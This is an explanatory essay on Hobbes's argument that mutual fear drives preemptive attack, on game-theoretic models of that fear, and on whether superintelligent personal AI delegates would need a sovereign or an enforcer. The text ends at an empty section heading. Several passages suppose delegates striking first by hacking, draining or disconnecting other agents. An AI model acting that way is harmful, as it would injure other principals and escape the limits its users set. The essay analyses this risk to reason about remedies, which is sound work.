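# Fear, preemptive attack and the case for a sovereign over AI agents

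## The question and the ideas it needs

Two armed strangers who would both rather walk away may still shoot, because each fears that the other will shoot first. In the seventeenth century, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes based a theory of government partly on this fear, and concluded that only a ruler with power over everyone can remove it. Philosophers, game theorists and historians have disputed his conclusion ever since. Now some AI researchers, a British research agency and the head of Meta look forward to a society in which every person has an AI agent acting for them, and those agents might be in roughly the same position as the armed strangers.

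In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gives a modern version of the strangers' problem. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. The burglar would like to leave quietly, and the householder would like him to. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot. He may also think the householder suspects him of wanting to shoot, and so on. Schelling had the United States and the Soviet Union in mind, but the problem can arise without weapons. Two business partners are in the same position if each is slightly tempted to run off with the joint assets and knows that the other suspects this.

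### No one to turn to

The householder and the burglar have nobody to appeal to when they meet. Hobbes called this situation the state of nature, a condition in which no one has the power to settle disputes and protect everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy* describes it as the absence of any agency with both recognised authority to arbitrate and the power to enforce its decisions. Because the definition depends on whether anyone could stop a fight, a state of nature can be quiet for years. Hobbes's examples included civil war and the relations between rulers, who have no ruler above them. A householder in a modern city is in something like a state of nature only for the few minutes before the police can arrive.

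A sovereign, or common power, is a person or body strong enough to make all parties keep the peace, and subject to none of them. It can be a king or an assembly. Hobbes wanted the sovereign's authority to be undivided and unlimited, but punishing an attack requires much less. An enforcer is anything that reliably penalises attack, with or without a sovereign's full authority. Suppose two feuding firms each leave a large deposit with a bank and agree that whichever firm sabotages the other forfeits its money. The bank is an enforcer, though it can't tax the firms, make laws for them or tell them what to do in other matters.

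### Motives for attack

If a householder shoots a burglar because the burglar's arm has begun to move, he makes a preemptive attack, meant to forestall an attack he expects. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes called this "anticipation" and the distrust behind it "diffidence". If the burglar is unarmed but running to his van to get a rifle, shooting him on the way is a preventive attack, because the householder attacks now to avoid facing a stronger opponent later. A burglar who breaks in to kill the owner and take the silver makes a predatory attack, because he attacks for gain, whatever the owner intends.

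A person who attacks preemptively believes the other person is about to attack, and he loses that motive if he stops believing it. The motive for prevention can remain even when he knows the other person has no plan to attack today, because he worries about what the other person will do once he has the rifle. Predation is not driven by fear, and learning that the victim is harmless encourages the predator.

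Preemption also requires a first-strike advantage, meaning that a party gains by attacking before the other does. If both guns were so inaccurate that the first shot nearly always missed and the other person could always fire back, shooting first would gain very little. The householder might be just as frightened, but fear would no longer be much of a reason to shoot.

### Two games

Game theorists separate fear from greed with two small tables. In each table below, the householder chooses a row and the burglar simultaneously chooses a column. Each cell lists the householder's payoff first and the burglar's second, and higher is better. The first table uses Schelling's numbers.

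| Assurance game | Burglar holds fire | Burglar shoots |
|---|---|---|
| **Householder holds fire** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **Householder shoots** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Both people do best when both hold fire. But a householder who expects the other person to shoot does better by shooting (a payoff of 0) than by holding fire (−0.5). An assurance game, also called a stag hunt, is one in which each player prefers peace if the other keeps the peace and prefers to attack if the other attacks.

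The householder's best choice in this game depends on the probability *p* she assigns to the burglar shooting, and the burglar can do the same calculation about her. Her expected payoff from holding fire is (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−0.5), or 1 − 1.5*p*. Her expected payoff from shooting is (1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p* × 0, or 0.5 − 0.5*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.5, so if she thinks the burglar is more likely than not to shoot, she does better to shoot, even though she wants nothing from him and both of them would prefer that nobody fired.

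Now suppose that only the lone shooter's payoff changes, rising from 0.5 to 1.5, perhaps because the survivor keeps the contents of the house and nobody investigates the shooting.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Burglar holds fire | Burglar shoots |
|---|---|---|
| **Householder holds fire** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Householder shoots** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

The householder gains half a point by shooting, whether the burglar holds fire (1.5 against 1) or shoots (0 against −0.5), so the probability *p* doesn't affect her choice. She would do better to shoot even if she were certain that the burglar would never fire, which means fear isn't needed to explain the result.

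This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which attacking pays better whatever the other player does. The name comes from a story about two prisoners in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) states the general condition as *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Here *T* is the payoff for attacking a peaceful player, *R* the payoff for mutual peace, *P* the payoff for mutual attack and *S* the payoff for being attacked while peaceful. In the assurance game, the order of *R* and *T* is reversed, so mutual peace pays best. The entry adds that each player in a prisoner's dilemma needs to know only their own payoffs to see that attacking is better. In an assurance game, each player also has to guess what the other will do.

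*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) distinguishes two incentives to attack. The predatory incentive is what a player gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, and the preemptive incentive is what a player gains by attacking an aggressive one. The paper's model runs over many rounds, so it compares a surprise attack with the value of lasting peace. For a single meeting, the comparison is with the peace payoff in the table. The two games above have the same preemptive incentive, 0.5, and differ only in the predatory incentive, which is −0.5 in the assurance game and +0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma.

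Which remedies work depends on which game the people are in. In the assurance game, it would be enough to convince each person that the other will probably hold fire, and a reputation or a believable promise might do that. Reassurance is useless in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who feels safe attacks anyway. A penalty works in both games. If an enforcer reliably takes more than half a point from anyone who shoots, holding fire becomes the better choice whatever the other person does.

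### A society of personal delegates

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. A personal delegate is an AI agent that acts for one person, called its principal, and is loyal to that person within set limits. In the society discussed here, everyone has a delegate, and the delegates are superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

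Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, published one of the fullest accounts of such a society in 2025. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute by a private deal, without regulation. In practice bargaining is expensive because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them, so governments fall back on bans and general rules. Krier proposes giving everyone a "personal advocate", an agent that would negotiate, compare offers, monitor and verify for its principal at almost no cost.

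Krier illustrates this with diesel fumes. The advocate for a family whose child has asthma announces a high price for any delivery truck to use the street. The truck's agent either pays the residents or takes another route, whichever costs less. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the other agents drop their prices and clear the road for her. Advocates could handle noise in the same way, taking into account that a principal tolerates loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday. Ten thousand residents could also form a bloc almost instantly and set a single price for a factory to emit more.

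Krier wants these advocates to obey their principals only within certain limits. The law comes first, so no advocate may help with fraud or with an attack on a hospital's computers. The company that provides the agent sets further terms within the law, and the user may tune the agent freely within those terms. Krier concedes that the hardest part in practice will be building an agent that is mostly aligned to its user and showing that it is. The state remains as a "framework guarantor" of contracts and basic rights.

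Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of research, has built a programme around a similar picture and borrows the pollution example from Krier. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the February version of the programme's thesis, describes agents as "our faithful representatives", which would negotiate and verify on people's behalf. It contrasts a world of many agents, each with its own objectives and its principal's private information, with a world that has one all-powerful AI. ARIA thinks the many-agent world needs agents that follow their principals' preferences, agents capable enough for their tasks, and a way for agents with competing aims to deal with one another safely. It leaves the first two to industry and works on the third.

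The tools ARIA has in mind are cryptography and secure hardware. An agent might use them to prove that it has deleted a file, to let another agent inspect its code, or to commit to a future action in a way that others can check. If Schelling's burglar could prove in this way that he was going to leave without firing, the householder would have no preemptive reason to shoot. ARIA hopes agents will be able to make contracts of this kind without intermediaries.

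Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has made the most popular version of the proposal. His letter of 30 July 2025, *Personal Superintelligence*, promises everyone a superintelligence that knows them well and helps them reach their own goals. He contrasts this with a future in which someone directs superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work and people live on a share of the output. The letter is mostly about what an agent will do for its owner. Krier and ARIA give far more thought to what happens when one person's agent meets another's, which is where any danger of a first strike would arise.

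People can already get a delegate in a modest sense, one that runs errands for a single person under limits that a company sets. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, at first only for adults in the United States. In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Barbara Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, and that it runs on its own virtual machine, which also holds the user's data. A second agent called Sentinel helps ensure that Muse does nothing online without the user's approval, according to Schenck (2026) in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*.

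The rest is still a proposal at the end of 2026. There is no place where everyone has a delegate, and no delegate yet outperforms the best people in nearly every field. Prices that agents negotiate street by street haven't replaced traffic rules. ARIA's infrastructure is at the research stage. A call for proposals from ARIA (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects of three to eighteen months. According to the thesis itself, the cryptography isn't yet practical for many uses, and secure hardware is practical but gives weaker guarantees.

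One delegate could attack another by breaking into its computers, emptying the accounts it manages, or cutting it off from the network so that its principal has nobody acting for them. If a delegate could do this before its victim had time to respond, it would have a first-strike advantage. Whether it used that advantage would depend on what it stood to gain and what it expected the other delegate to do.

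The first question is whether superintelligent delegates loyal to principals who mostly want to be left in peace would have reason to strike first. If they would, the second question is whether the remedy has to be a sovereign over all of them, or whether a narrower enforcer or a reliable way for delegates to show one another their intentions would be enough. Answering yes to the first question doesn't settle the second, because the kind of fear found in the assurance game has more than one possible remedy.

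## What Hobbes argued, premise by premise

Hobbes argued first that people without a government live in a state of war, and then that only a sovereign can end it. He published both arguments in *De Cive* in 1642 and, with large changes, in *Leviathan* in 1651, after civil war had broken out in England.

### From equality to war

The argument for war takes up a few pages of *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, which is chapter 13 of *Leviathan*. With some help from the opening chapter of *De Cive*, it has these premises:

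1. The weakest person can kill the strongest.
2. No one can be sure of another person's intentions.
3. Striking first is the best defence.
4. Some people seek conquest beyond what their safety requires.
5. Everyone may do what they judge their survival needs.

Hobbes concludes that without a common power, even people who want only to be safe have reason to attack, and everyone is at war with everyone else.

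Hobbes knew that some people are stronger or quicker than others, but he thought a weak man could still kill a strong one by plotting against him, bringing friends or attacking while he sleeps. In *De Cive*, he calls people equals if they can do equal things to one another, and killing is the greatest thing anyone can do. Two people who want the same thing will therefore both try for it, since neither is hopelessly outmatched, and even the stronger one isn't safe. Hobbes thought that a party with "sure and irresistible" power would have a right to rule the rest, and in that case the argument would lead to a master instead of a war of all against all.

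Hobbes mostly takes the premise about intentions for granted. He writes in chapter 13 that war lasts as long as there is "no assurance to the contrary", and in *De Cive* that people can neither expect security from others nor promise it to themselves. He thinks people can't reliably judge one another's strength either, because only a battle reveals who is stronger.

In chapter 13, Hobbes uses "anticipation" to mean mastering as many people as one can, by force or trickery, until nobody is left who could be a danger. Some of those people may have planned nothing, so anticipation includes preventive attack as well as preemptive attack on someone about to strike. Hobbes states the preventive reasoning most plainly in *De Cive*, where he says that someone who has a weaker person in his power should secure that person's obedience now. Letting the person go would create an enemy who may later be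 strong enough to make the outcome of a fight uncertain.

Hobbes says little about why attack should be better than defence. He remarks in *De Cive* that it is hard to guard against an invader, even one who comes with few men and poor supplies. Piirimäe (2006), in *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan*, adds that nobody can be constantly on the alert for plots and hostile alliances. Both points depend on the available weapons and walls, because a frightened person who can keep out every intruder with a cheap lock can buy one instead of attacking.

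Some people enjoy their own power and keep taking territory after they are safe, and each conquest makes them stronger. Hobbes thinks that people who "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds" can't hold out for long against such neighbours by defence alone, and so have to expand too.

The last premise is that people are permitted to do whatever they judge necessary to protect their lives. Hobbes argues that everyone avoids death as naturally as a stone falls, so protecting one's life can't be unreasonable. A right to protect one's life would be useless without a right to the necessary means. Each person must judge which means are necessary, because anyone who claimed to judge my danger for me would be my equal, and I could judge his judgment in turn. Everyone therefore has a right to everything, though Hobbes admits that this right is worth almost nothing when all the neighbours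 have it too. The permission removes a reason for holding back, since a person who attacks out of honest fear does no injustice, but it doesn't give anyone a motive to attack. Someone who claims necessity without believing it still breaks the law of nature.

### What counts as fear, and what counts as war

Some of Hobbes's critics objected that people so afraid of one another could not have stood the sight of each other, let alone formed a society. Hobbes replied that they had confused fear with fright. By fear he meant "a certain foresight of future evil", which includes distrusting people, watching them and taking precautions. People who shut their doors at night are afraid in this sense, and so is a strong army that asks for talks because it might lose. Such fear need not be an emotion. By this definition, a shipping company fears shipwreck if it insures its cargo, and a computer program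 would fear an attack if it estimated the chance of one and prepared for it.

Hobbes defines war just as broadly. It is any period in which people are known to be disposed to fight and nobody has assurance that they won't. In chapter 13 he compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days, even if it isn't always raining. Two neighbours who have never fought are at war if each keeps a loaded gun by the door for the other and both know it. War does damage largely because people stop farming, building and shipping goods when others may take the proceeds, so life is poor as well as dangerous.

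This makes the conclusion harder to refute, because years without bloodshed don't count against it. A critic has to show that people without a common power had good reason to expect peace to last. But it also makes the conclusion weaker, because the case for submitting to an absolute ruler is less obvious if people in the state of nature live under a threat of violence that is seldom carried out than if they face murder daily.

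Hobbes answers readers who doubt him by pointing to their own habits. They arm themselves for a journey, lock their doors at night and lock their chests against their own children and servants, even though there are laws and armed officers to protect them. These habits are good evidence that people distrust one another, but not that they would rather strike first, since a lock is a means of defence.

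### From war to a sovereign

Hobbes thinks that because war is so bad, reason tells people to seek peace, and to give up their right to everything if others will do the same. But someone has to go first. In *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, he discusses covenants, which are agreements in which at least one side performs later. If two enemies agree to disarm and one hands over his weapons on Monday, he has only the other's word that he will do the same on Tuesday. Hobbes says that the man who goes first "does but betray himself to his enemy". In the state of nature, any reasonable suspicion therefore voids such a covenant, provided that the suspicion arises from something new since the agreement.

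Hobbes thinks only pride in keeping one's word and fear of the consequences of breaking it can strengthen a promise, and he considers such pride too rare to rely on. An oath adds the fear of God, but he thinks most people fear other people more. He therefore concludes in *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, chapter 17, that covenants without the sword "are but words".

Hobbes argues in chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, that the punishment must be greater than the benefit people expect from breaking their covenant. An enforcer could impose such a punishment without having authority over anything else, so Hobbes needs further reasons to show that the enforcer must be a sovereign.

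Hobbes also answers an opponent he calls the Foole, who says it is reasonable to break a covenant whenever one would benefit. His reply applies only where the other party has already performed or where some power will compel performance. A captor who frees a prisoner in return for a promised ransom has already performed, and Hobbes thinks the prisoner should pay. His main reason for keeping such covenants is that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. Anyone who openly holds the Foole's view can join an alliance, or stay in one, only if the other members make a mistake. It isn't reasonable to risk one's life on other people's mistakes, so breaking the covenant is unreasonable even when it happens to turn out well.

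This is a good argument against small betrayals that others are likely to discover. It is less convincing against the Foole's favourite case, a betrayal that wins him so much power that he no longer needs allies. Hobbes answers that a rebel can't reasonably expect to succeed and that, if he did, he would teach others to rebel against him. How well this answer works depends on the rebel's odds of success. Hobbes's reply to the Foole also creates a difficulty for his own case, because it implies that reputation can make people keep some promises without a sovereign. He then has to explain why people couldn't simply form alliances instead.

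Hobbes argues in Chapter 17 that alliances without a sovereign can't provide lasting security. A small alliance invites attack because a few extra fighters on the other side are enough to defeat it. A large group in which everyone follows their own judgment will quarrel over how to use its strength, and a few people who agree with one another can defeat it. Uniting for a single war doesn't help for long, because the allies' interests diverge again after the victory.

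Hobbes argues that bees and ants, which Aristotle counted as political animals, can live together without a ruler because they don't compete for honour and what is good for each is good for all. They also never think they could govern better, and they have no speech with which to make good look like evil. Their agreement is natural, whereas people agree only by covenant.

Hobbes uses the idea of representation to explain how many people can become one power. In chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, he defines an actor as someone who speaks or acts for another person, and the author as the person who "owns" those words and acts, or takes responsibility for them as his own. A covenant the actor makes binds the author as though the author had made it, but only if it falls within the actor's commission. A personal delegate would be an actor, with its principal as the author.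 A crowd becomes one person when each member authorises the same representative. According to a chapter in Springborg's (2007) collection, this idea of representation is new in *Leviathan*, and Hobbes never speaks of representatives in *De Cive*.

The founding covenant in chapter 17 is therefore an agreement of everyone with everyone. Each person gives up the right of governing himself to one man or assembly, on condition that the others do so too, and authorises all that the man or assembly does. The sovereign promises nothing in return. In chapter 18, Hobbes infers that a subject can't accuse the sovereign of injustice, because the subject is the author of the act he is complaining about. This inference requires that the subjects have given the sovereign unlimited authority. Hobbes had allowed in chapter 16 that people can give a representative limited authority, in which case only the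 acts they authorised count as their own.

Hobbes rejects limits on the sovereign mainly because somebody would have to judge whether the sovereign had exceeded them. Suppose a king has promised to levy no tax without consent, and his subjects disagree about whether he has broken the promise. If nobody has the authority to decide, they will have to fight, which is what they set up a king to avoid. Hobbes also argues that the sovereign's main powers are useless when separated. Courts need an army to carry out their judgments, an army needs money, and a ruler who gives up control of religious teaching may find that preachers have frightened his subjects into rebellion. The sovereign can safely hand over lesser powers, such as coining money. Hobbes blamed the English civil war on the opinion that King, Lords and Commons shared sovereign power.

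The argument about the missing judge is the better of the two. It shows that someone must interpret any limit on the sovereign, and that people may fight if they can't agree on who that is. But it doesn't show that the same body must have the last word on every subject, or that people will usually fight when nobody has the last word.

Hobbes expected readers to object that an unlimited ruler may be cruel or greedy. He answers in chapter 18 that no form of government does harm comparable to that of civil war, and that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because they draw their strength from their subjects' vigour. The second claim is too strong, since a ruler may fear a vigorous subject as a rival. But Hobbes needs only a weaker version of the first, that bad government is usually a lesser evil than civil war.

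### Whether fear is enough

The founding covenant seems to be the kind of promise that Hobbes says is worthless, because no sovereign exists yet to enforce it. Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, thinks commentators have worried too much about this. He separates three problems: why people attack preemptively, whether they have reason to keep covenants, and how they could leave the state of nature. He thinks Hobbes has to solve only the first. Hobbes was trying to persuade people who already had a government to obey it, and if nobody could ever escape the state of nature, they would have even more reason to avoid it. This is a fair defence of Hobbes, who also says that many sovereigns gained power by conquest, but it does little to help people who have no common power and want to create one.

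Keeping the problems apart also prevents the common mistake of using Hobbes's reply to the Foole as an argument against striking first. The reply may show that I should keep my word to an ally who has kept his, but it doesn't address whether I should wait for a stranger, who has promised me nothing, to make the first move.

Hobbes thought fear was only one of the reasons people attack each other. In chapter 13 he names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence (distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation. He starts with competition. Two people who want something they can't both have become enemies, so a man who plants and builds can expect others to join forces and take his crops, and perhaps his liberty or life. Hobbes introduces distrust only after this. The farmer is afraid because others would gain by robbing him.

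*The State of Nature*, a set of Pomona College course notes, concludes that diffidence probably can't cause war without competition, since people with nothing to gain from a fight have little reason to expect one. That seems right about how the fear begins. But once it has begun, two peaceful people may each come to fear that the other will attack out of fear. How far this mutual fear can grow from a very small doubt is a question for formal models.

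Interpreters have had trouble deciding how much reason and how much passion to attribute to people in Hobbes's state of nature. David Gauthier's 1969 study began the modern practice of reading Hobbes through game theory. If people are reasonable enough to prefer mutual peace to a successful attack, they are in an assurance game, and it seems they could simply agree to be peaceful. Piirimäe reports that by 1988 Gauthier held that the state of nature only looks like a prisoner's dilemma, because passions upset an agreement that reason supports.

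Jean Hampton examined a similar account and objected that it depends on too many people being ruled by passion. People that unruly could hardly set up a sovereign. She suggested that they are shortsighted instead. They meet repeatedly and would benefit from cooperating, but they see only the immediate gain from betrayal. Piirimäe replies that repetition helps people trading a horse for a cow, because someone who is cheated can learn from it, but a person who disarms in front of an enemy may not survive to learn anything.

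Gregory Kavka's distinction between "moderates", who want to be safe, and "dominators", who want to rule, offers a way to combine the two. In Eggers's analysis, two moderates are in an assurance game and two dominators are in a prisoner's dilemma. A moderate usually can't tell which type he has met. If he has met a dominator, the dominator will attack whatever he does, so he does better to attack too.

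Whether this leads to general war depends on how many dominators there are and how cautious the moderates are. Eggers assumes that moderates consider only the worst outcome of each choice, a decision rule called maximin. In the assurance game with the burglar, the householder's worst result is −0.5 if she holds fire and 0 if she shoots. By this rule she shoots even if she thinks the chance that the burglar will fire is one in a million, rather than only when it is above one half. Maximin makes the war easy to derive, but few people live by a rule that would stop them from opening the door to a stranger.

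Piirimäe adds glory to the same game, which leads to more fighting. He uses a formula from the political theorist Michael Taylor in which people care about both their own payoff and "eminence", the amount by which their payoff exceeds the other person's. If α is the weight they put on eminence, their utility is α × (own − other's) + (1 − α) × own, which simplifies to own − α × other's.

Under this formula, mutual peace is worth 1 − α to the householder. Shooting a burglar who holds fire is worth 0.5 + 0.5α, because she takes some satisfaction in his loss. At α = 0.5, for example, shooting him is worth 0.75 and peace only 0.5. Once α is above one third, shooting is the better choice, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma even though the material payoffs are the same.

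Piirimäe's argument requires only enough reckless glory-seekers to worry everyone else, and he doesn't believe that most people are like this. With the payoffs he thinks closest to Hobbes (4 for mutual peace, 3.5 for attacking a peaceful person, 2 for mutual attack and 0.5 for being the victim), a person who doesn't care about eminence does better by attacking if the chance of meeting a glory-seeker is above 25%. He concedes that such numbers are conjectural, but they show that a fairly small minority can be enough when being the victim is far worse than fighting.

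Gabriella Slomp argues that Hobbes's people dread violent death so much that they would prefer subjection to war, and so would have no reason to attack first if they could submit. Piirimäe replies that Hobbes says in *Leviathan* that most people would sooner risk their lives than leave an insult unavenged. Eggers replies that a person under attack may be killed before he can surrender.

Eggers rejects Piirimäe's use of glory. In chapter 13, glory is mostly a touchy reaction to being undervalued, not a wish to dominate, and Hobbes introduces the conquerors with the word "also", as an extra reason for anticipation. Eggers traces the fear to competition for things that people need to survive. If two people reach a well that holds enough water for one, neither can give way and live, so they have no peaceful outcome. Hobbes recommends a lottery for things that people can neither divide nor share,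 but it would presumably fail here because the loser would have every reason to fight. Such cases needn't be common, because once people know that they may happen, even moderates will try to build up reserves and power in advance, at their neighbours' expense.

This fits the order of chapter 13 better than Piirimäe's account does. It also makes the argument depend on local or occasional scarcity of vital goods, so people who were sure of having enough to live on would lose that reason for fear. They would still have the conquerors to fear, and Hobbes gives these a bigger part in *De Cive*, where the "temperate man" wants to hurt others only because he has to defend himself against someone who thinks himself superior.

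In *Hobbes on the Causes of War*, Abizadeh (2011) argues that Hobbes saw disagreement as the primary source of war, because people take it as a sign of contempt and can get angry over trivial slights. There is good support for this in Hobbes, who says that to disapprove of what a man says is tacitly to accuse him of error, and that no wars are fought more fiercely than those between sects of one religion or factions of one state. In a later paper, *Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes's Disagreement Theory of War*, Abizadeh adds that in *Leviathan* Hobbes abandoned his earlier view that war comes mainly from vainglorious people who pursue domination.

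But "primary" is hard to defend for *De Cive*, where Hobbes says that the most frequent reason people want to hurt each other is that they want the same thing and can't share it. Disagreement also explains the English civil war better than it explains a raid on a farm. If people fight mainly over goods, the sovereign's most important work is to settle who owns what and punish theft, whereas if they fight mainly because they feel insulted by one another's opinions, the control over books and preaching that Hobbes claims for the sovereign in chapter 18 of *Leviathan* matters much more to his remedy.

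## Formal models of attack from mutual fear

Two people who both want peace may each suspect that the other will attack out of fear. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small suspicion like this must grow when both people reason correctly. Hobbes's argument depends on it growing, since he thinks a few conquerors are enough to make everyone else dangerous. Schelling mostly concluded that it need not grow, but it is more likely to in later models, where people don't know one another's preferences.

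### Does fear feed on itself?

One way to model the problem is to give each layer of the householder's suspicions about the burglar its own probability. The chance that the householder shoots is then one minus the chance that all the suspicions are false. Schelling abandoned this approach because each probability is a separate guess, and nothing about the situation determines the next one.

He then gave each person a fixed chance of shooting when it would be unwise, whether through panic, error or a hidden wish to shoot, and assumed that both people know both chances. If both chances are 0.2 in the assurance game with the burglar, planning to hold fire is worth 0.64 to the householder and shooting is worth 0.4, so she plans to hold fire. The burglar makes the same calculation, and because each knows this, neither has any further reason for fear. The same is true whenever both chances are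 below 0.5. But if the burglar's chance is above 0.5, the householder does better to shoot in self-defence, and the burglar foresees this, so both are certain to shoot.

Schelling found that fear can build up gradually when people don't simply make the choice they calculate is best. A nervous householder facing a burglar may become a little more likely to shoot each time the burglar looks more nervous. A committee whose members disagree may become more likely to vote for war as the danger rises. Even a calm government can behave like this if it depends on a warning system. If it fears a surprise attack, it will accept weaker evidence that one has begun, which makes it more likely to attack after a false alarm. The other side then has more to fear and adjusts its own system in the same way.

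Both governments would be safer with less sensitive alarms, but neither can see what evidence the other will demand in a crisis. Schelling therefore suggested changes that the other side can see. A government could reduce its own ability to attack by surprise, or a rich one could pay for its rival's warning system. He compared this to two suspicious business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

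### How a few attackers infect the rest

Schelling's householder knows exactly how likely the burglar is to shoot without good reason. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, assumed instead that people don't know what their opponents want. Two players choose at the same time whether to attack or keep the peace. Attacking has a cost *c*, which can include danger and moral reluctance as well as expense. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings a gain *m*, and being attacked while peaceful brings a larger loss *d*.

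| Player's choice | Opponent attacks | Opponent keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | −*c* | *m* − *c* |
| **Keep the peace** | −*d* | 0 |

Each player knows their own cost but not the opponent's. Both know that costs are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum *C*. A player whose cost is below *m* is a committed attacker, who does better by attacking whether or not the opponent attacks. A player whose cost is above *d* keeps the peace either way. A player whose cost is between *m* and *d* has the preferences of the assurance game and wants to do the same as the opponent.

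Let *q* be the probability that the opponent attacks. Attacking is worth *m*(1 − *q*) − *c* on average, and keeping the peace is worth −*dq*. Attacking is therefore better whenever

*c* < *m* + *q*(*d* − *m*).

The right-hand side is the cutoff below which a player attacks, and it rises with *q*. Everyone knows that the committed attackers, a share *m*/*C* of the population, will attack in any case, so *q* is at least *m*/*C*. This raises the cutoff above *m*, and some people who would have preferred peace now attack as well. But everyone can work this out too, so *q* is higher still and the cutoff rises again. If the cutoff in one round of this reasoning is *x*, the share who attack is *x*/*C*, and the next cutoff is

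*m* + (*x*/*C*)(*d* − *m*).

The process stops if it reaches a cutoff that reproduces itself. Setting the expression equal to *x* and solving gives *x* = *mC*/(*C* − (*d* − *m*)), and dividing by *C* gives the share of people who attack, *m*/(*C* − (*d* − *m*)). This solution applies only when *C* is greater than *d*, so that some people would not attack even if they were sure of being struck. If *C* is less than *d*, there are no such people to stop the process, and everyone attacks.

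Suppose that *m* = 0.1, *d* = 3 and *C* = 2.5. Only 4% of people are committed attackers, and the other 96% would keep the peace with anyone who did the same. The cutoff starts at 0.1 and climbs to 0.22, 0.35, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.90. Each step is larger than the last, and the tenth takes the cutoff past 2.5, so everyone attacks. This is the only equilibrium, which is an outcome where nobody could do better by changing only their own choice.

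If *C* is raised to 3.5 and the other numbers stay the same, about 3% of people are committed attackers and 14% will keep the peace whatever happens. The steps get smaller and the cutoff settles at 0.58, so about 17% of people attack. When two people meet, both keep the peace about 69% of the time. The share of attackers rises steeply as *C* falls towards *d*, reaching half at *C* = 3.1 and about 91% at *C* = 3.01.

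Baliga and Sjöström spread people's costs evenly, so there is always somebody who needs only a little more fear to attack. That is why committed attackers can start a general war here even though they are only 4% of people, while a 20% chance of unwise shooting did nothing in Schelling's game. If all the uncommitted people had the average cost of 1.25, they would attack only if they put the chance of being attacked above about 40%, so knowing that 4% of people were committed attackers wouldn't move them. Even a small gap in the range of costs can stop the fear from spreading. If the people with costs between 0.1 and 0.25 had higher costs instead, the committed attackers would frighten nobody into joining them, and the other 96% could keep the peace.

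The fear can spread through reasoning alone, without anyone being attacked. But people have to carry the reasoning through ten steps and believe that others do too. A person might stop after two or three. A superintelligent delegate presumably wouldn't, so in this model its intelligence would make matters worse.

Fear also spreads only when a more aggressive opponent makes attack more attractive. In the game of chicken, each player wants to attack if the other will back down and to back down if the other attacks. Fear therefore makes players back down, and they attack when they aren't afraid enough. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström 2019) models rivals who can seize disputed territory and dare each other to respond. Their game resembles chicken if fighting is very destructive. It resembles the assurance game if fighting does little damage, the first mover has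 a large advantage, and the rivals would mind losing land more than they would enjoy gaining the same amount. Hobbes's argument from diffidence needs conditions that make the game resemble assurance.

### Adding an enforcer

Baliga and Sjöström have no enforcer in their basic model, but it is easy to add one. The calculation that follows is an extension of their model, not one of their results. Suppose that an enforcer reliably charges every attacker a penalty *p*. A player now attacks only if

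*c* < *m* − *p* + *q*(*d* − *m*).

Take the case where *C* is 2.5 and everyone attacks. If nobody expects to be attacked, *q* is 0, and even a person who can attack at no cost will keep the peace once *p* reaches *m*, or 0.1. If everybody expects to be attacked, *q* is 1, and the most reluctant person, whose cost is 2.5, will still attack unless *p* is at least *d* − *C*, or 0.5. There are therefore three ranges:

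| Penalty | What happens when *C* = 2.5 |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Everyone attacks |
| Between 0.1 and 0.5 | General peace and general war are both equilibria |
| Above 0.5 | Everyone keeps the peace |

A penalty of 0.09 leaves only 0.4% of people as committed attackers, but the fear still spreads to everyone. In the middle range there are no committed attackers left, and people attack only if they expect enough others to attack. The tipping point is (*p* − 0.1)/0.4 of the population. With a penalty of 0.3, for example, people end up at war if they expect more than half of the others to attack, and at peace if they expect fewer. (Exactly half is also an equilibrium, but any small change in expectations upsets it.) An enforcer this weak turns Hobbes's trap into an assurance game, in which people still need some reason to trust one another.

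A penalty just above 0.5, about a sixth of what a victim loses, removes the need for trust. In this calculation, the enforcer needs no other power over anyone, so it doesn't have to be a sovereign. But the penalty does have to be reliable, because an enforcer that catches only half of all attackers must double it.

The enforcer must also punish players who attack out of fear. Suppose it lets a player off if the opponent attacked as well. A player who is sure of being attacked then expects no penalty and still prefers losing at most 2.5 to losing 3, so general war remains an equilibrium however large the penalty is. A real court could try to find out who moved first, but in this game both sides move at once.

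Protecting victims also reduces attacks, without punishing anybody. If better defences or prompt compensation reduced *d* from 3 to 1, with *m* = 0.1 and *C* = 2.5 as before, about 6% of people would attack instead of everyone.

### Messages, provocations and inspections

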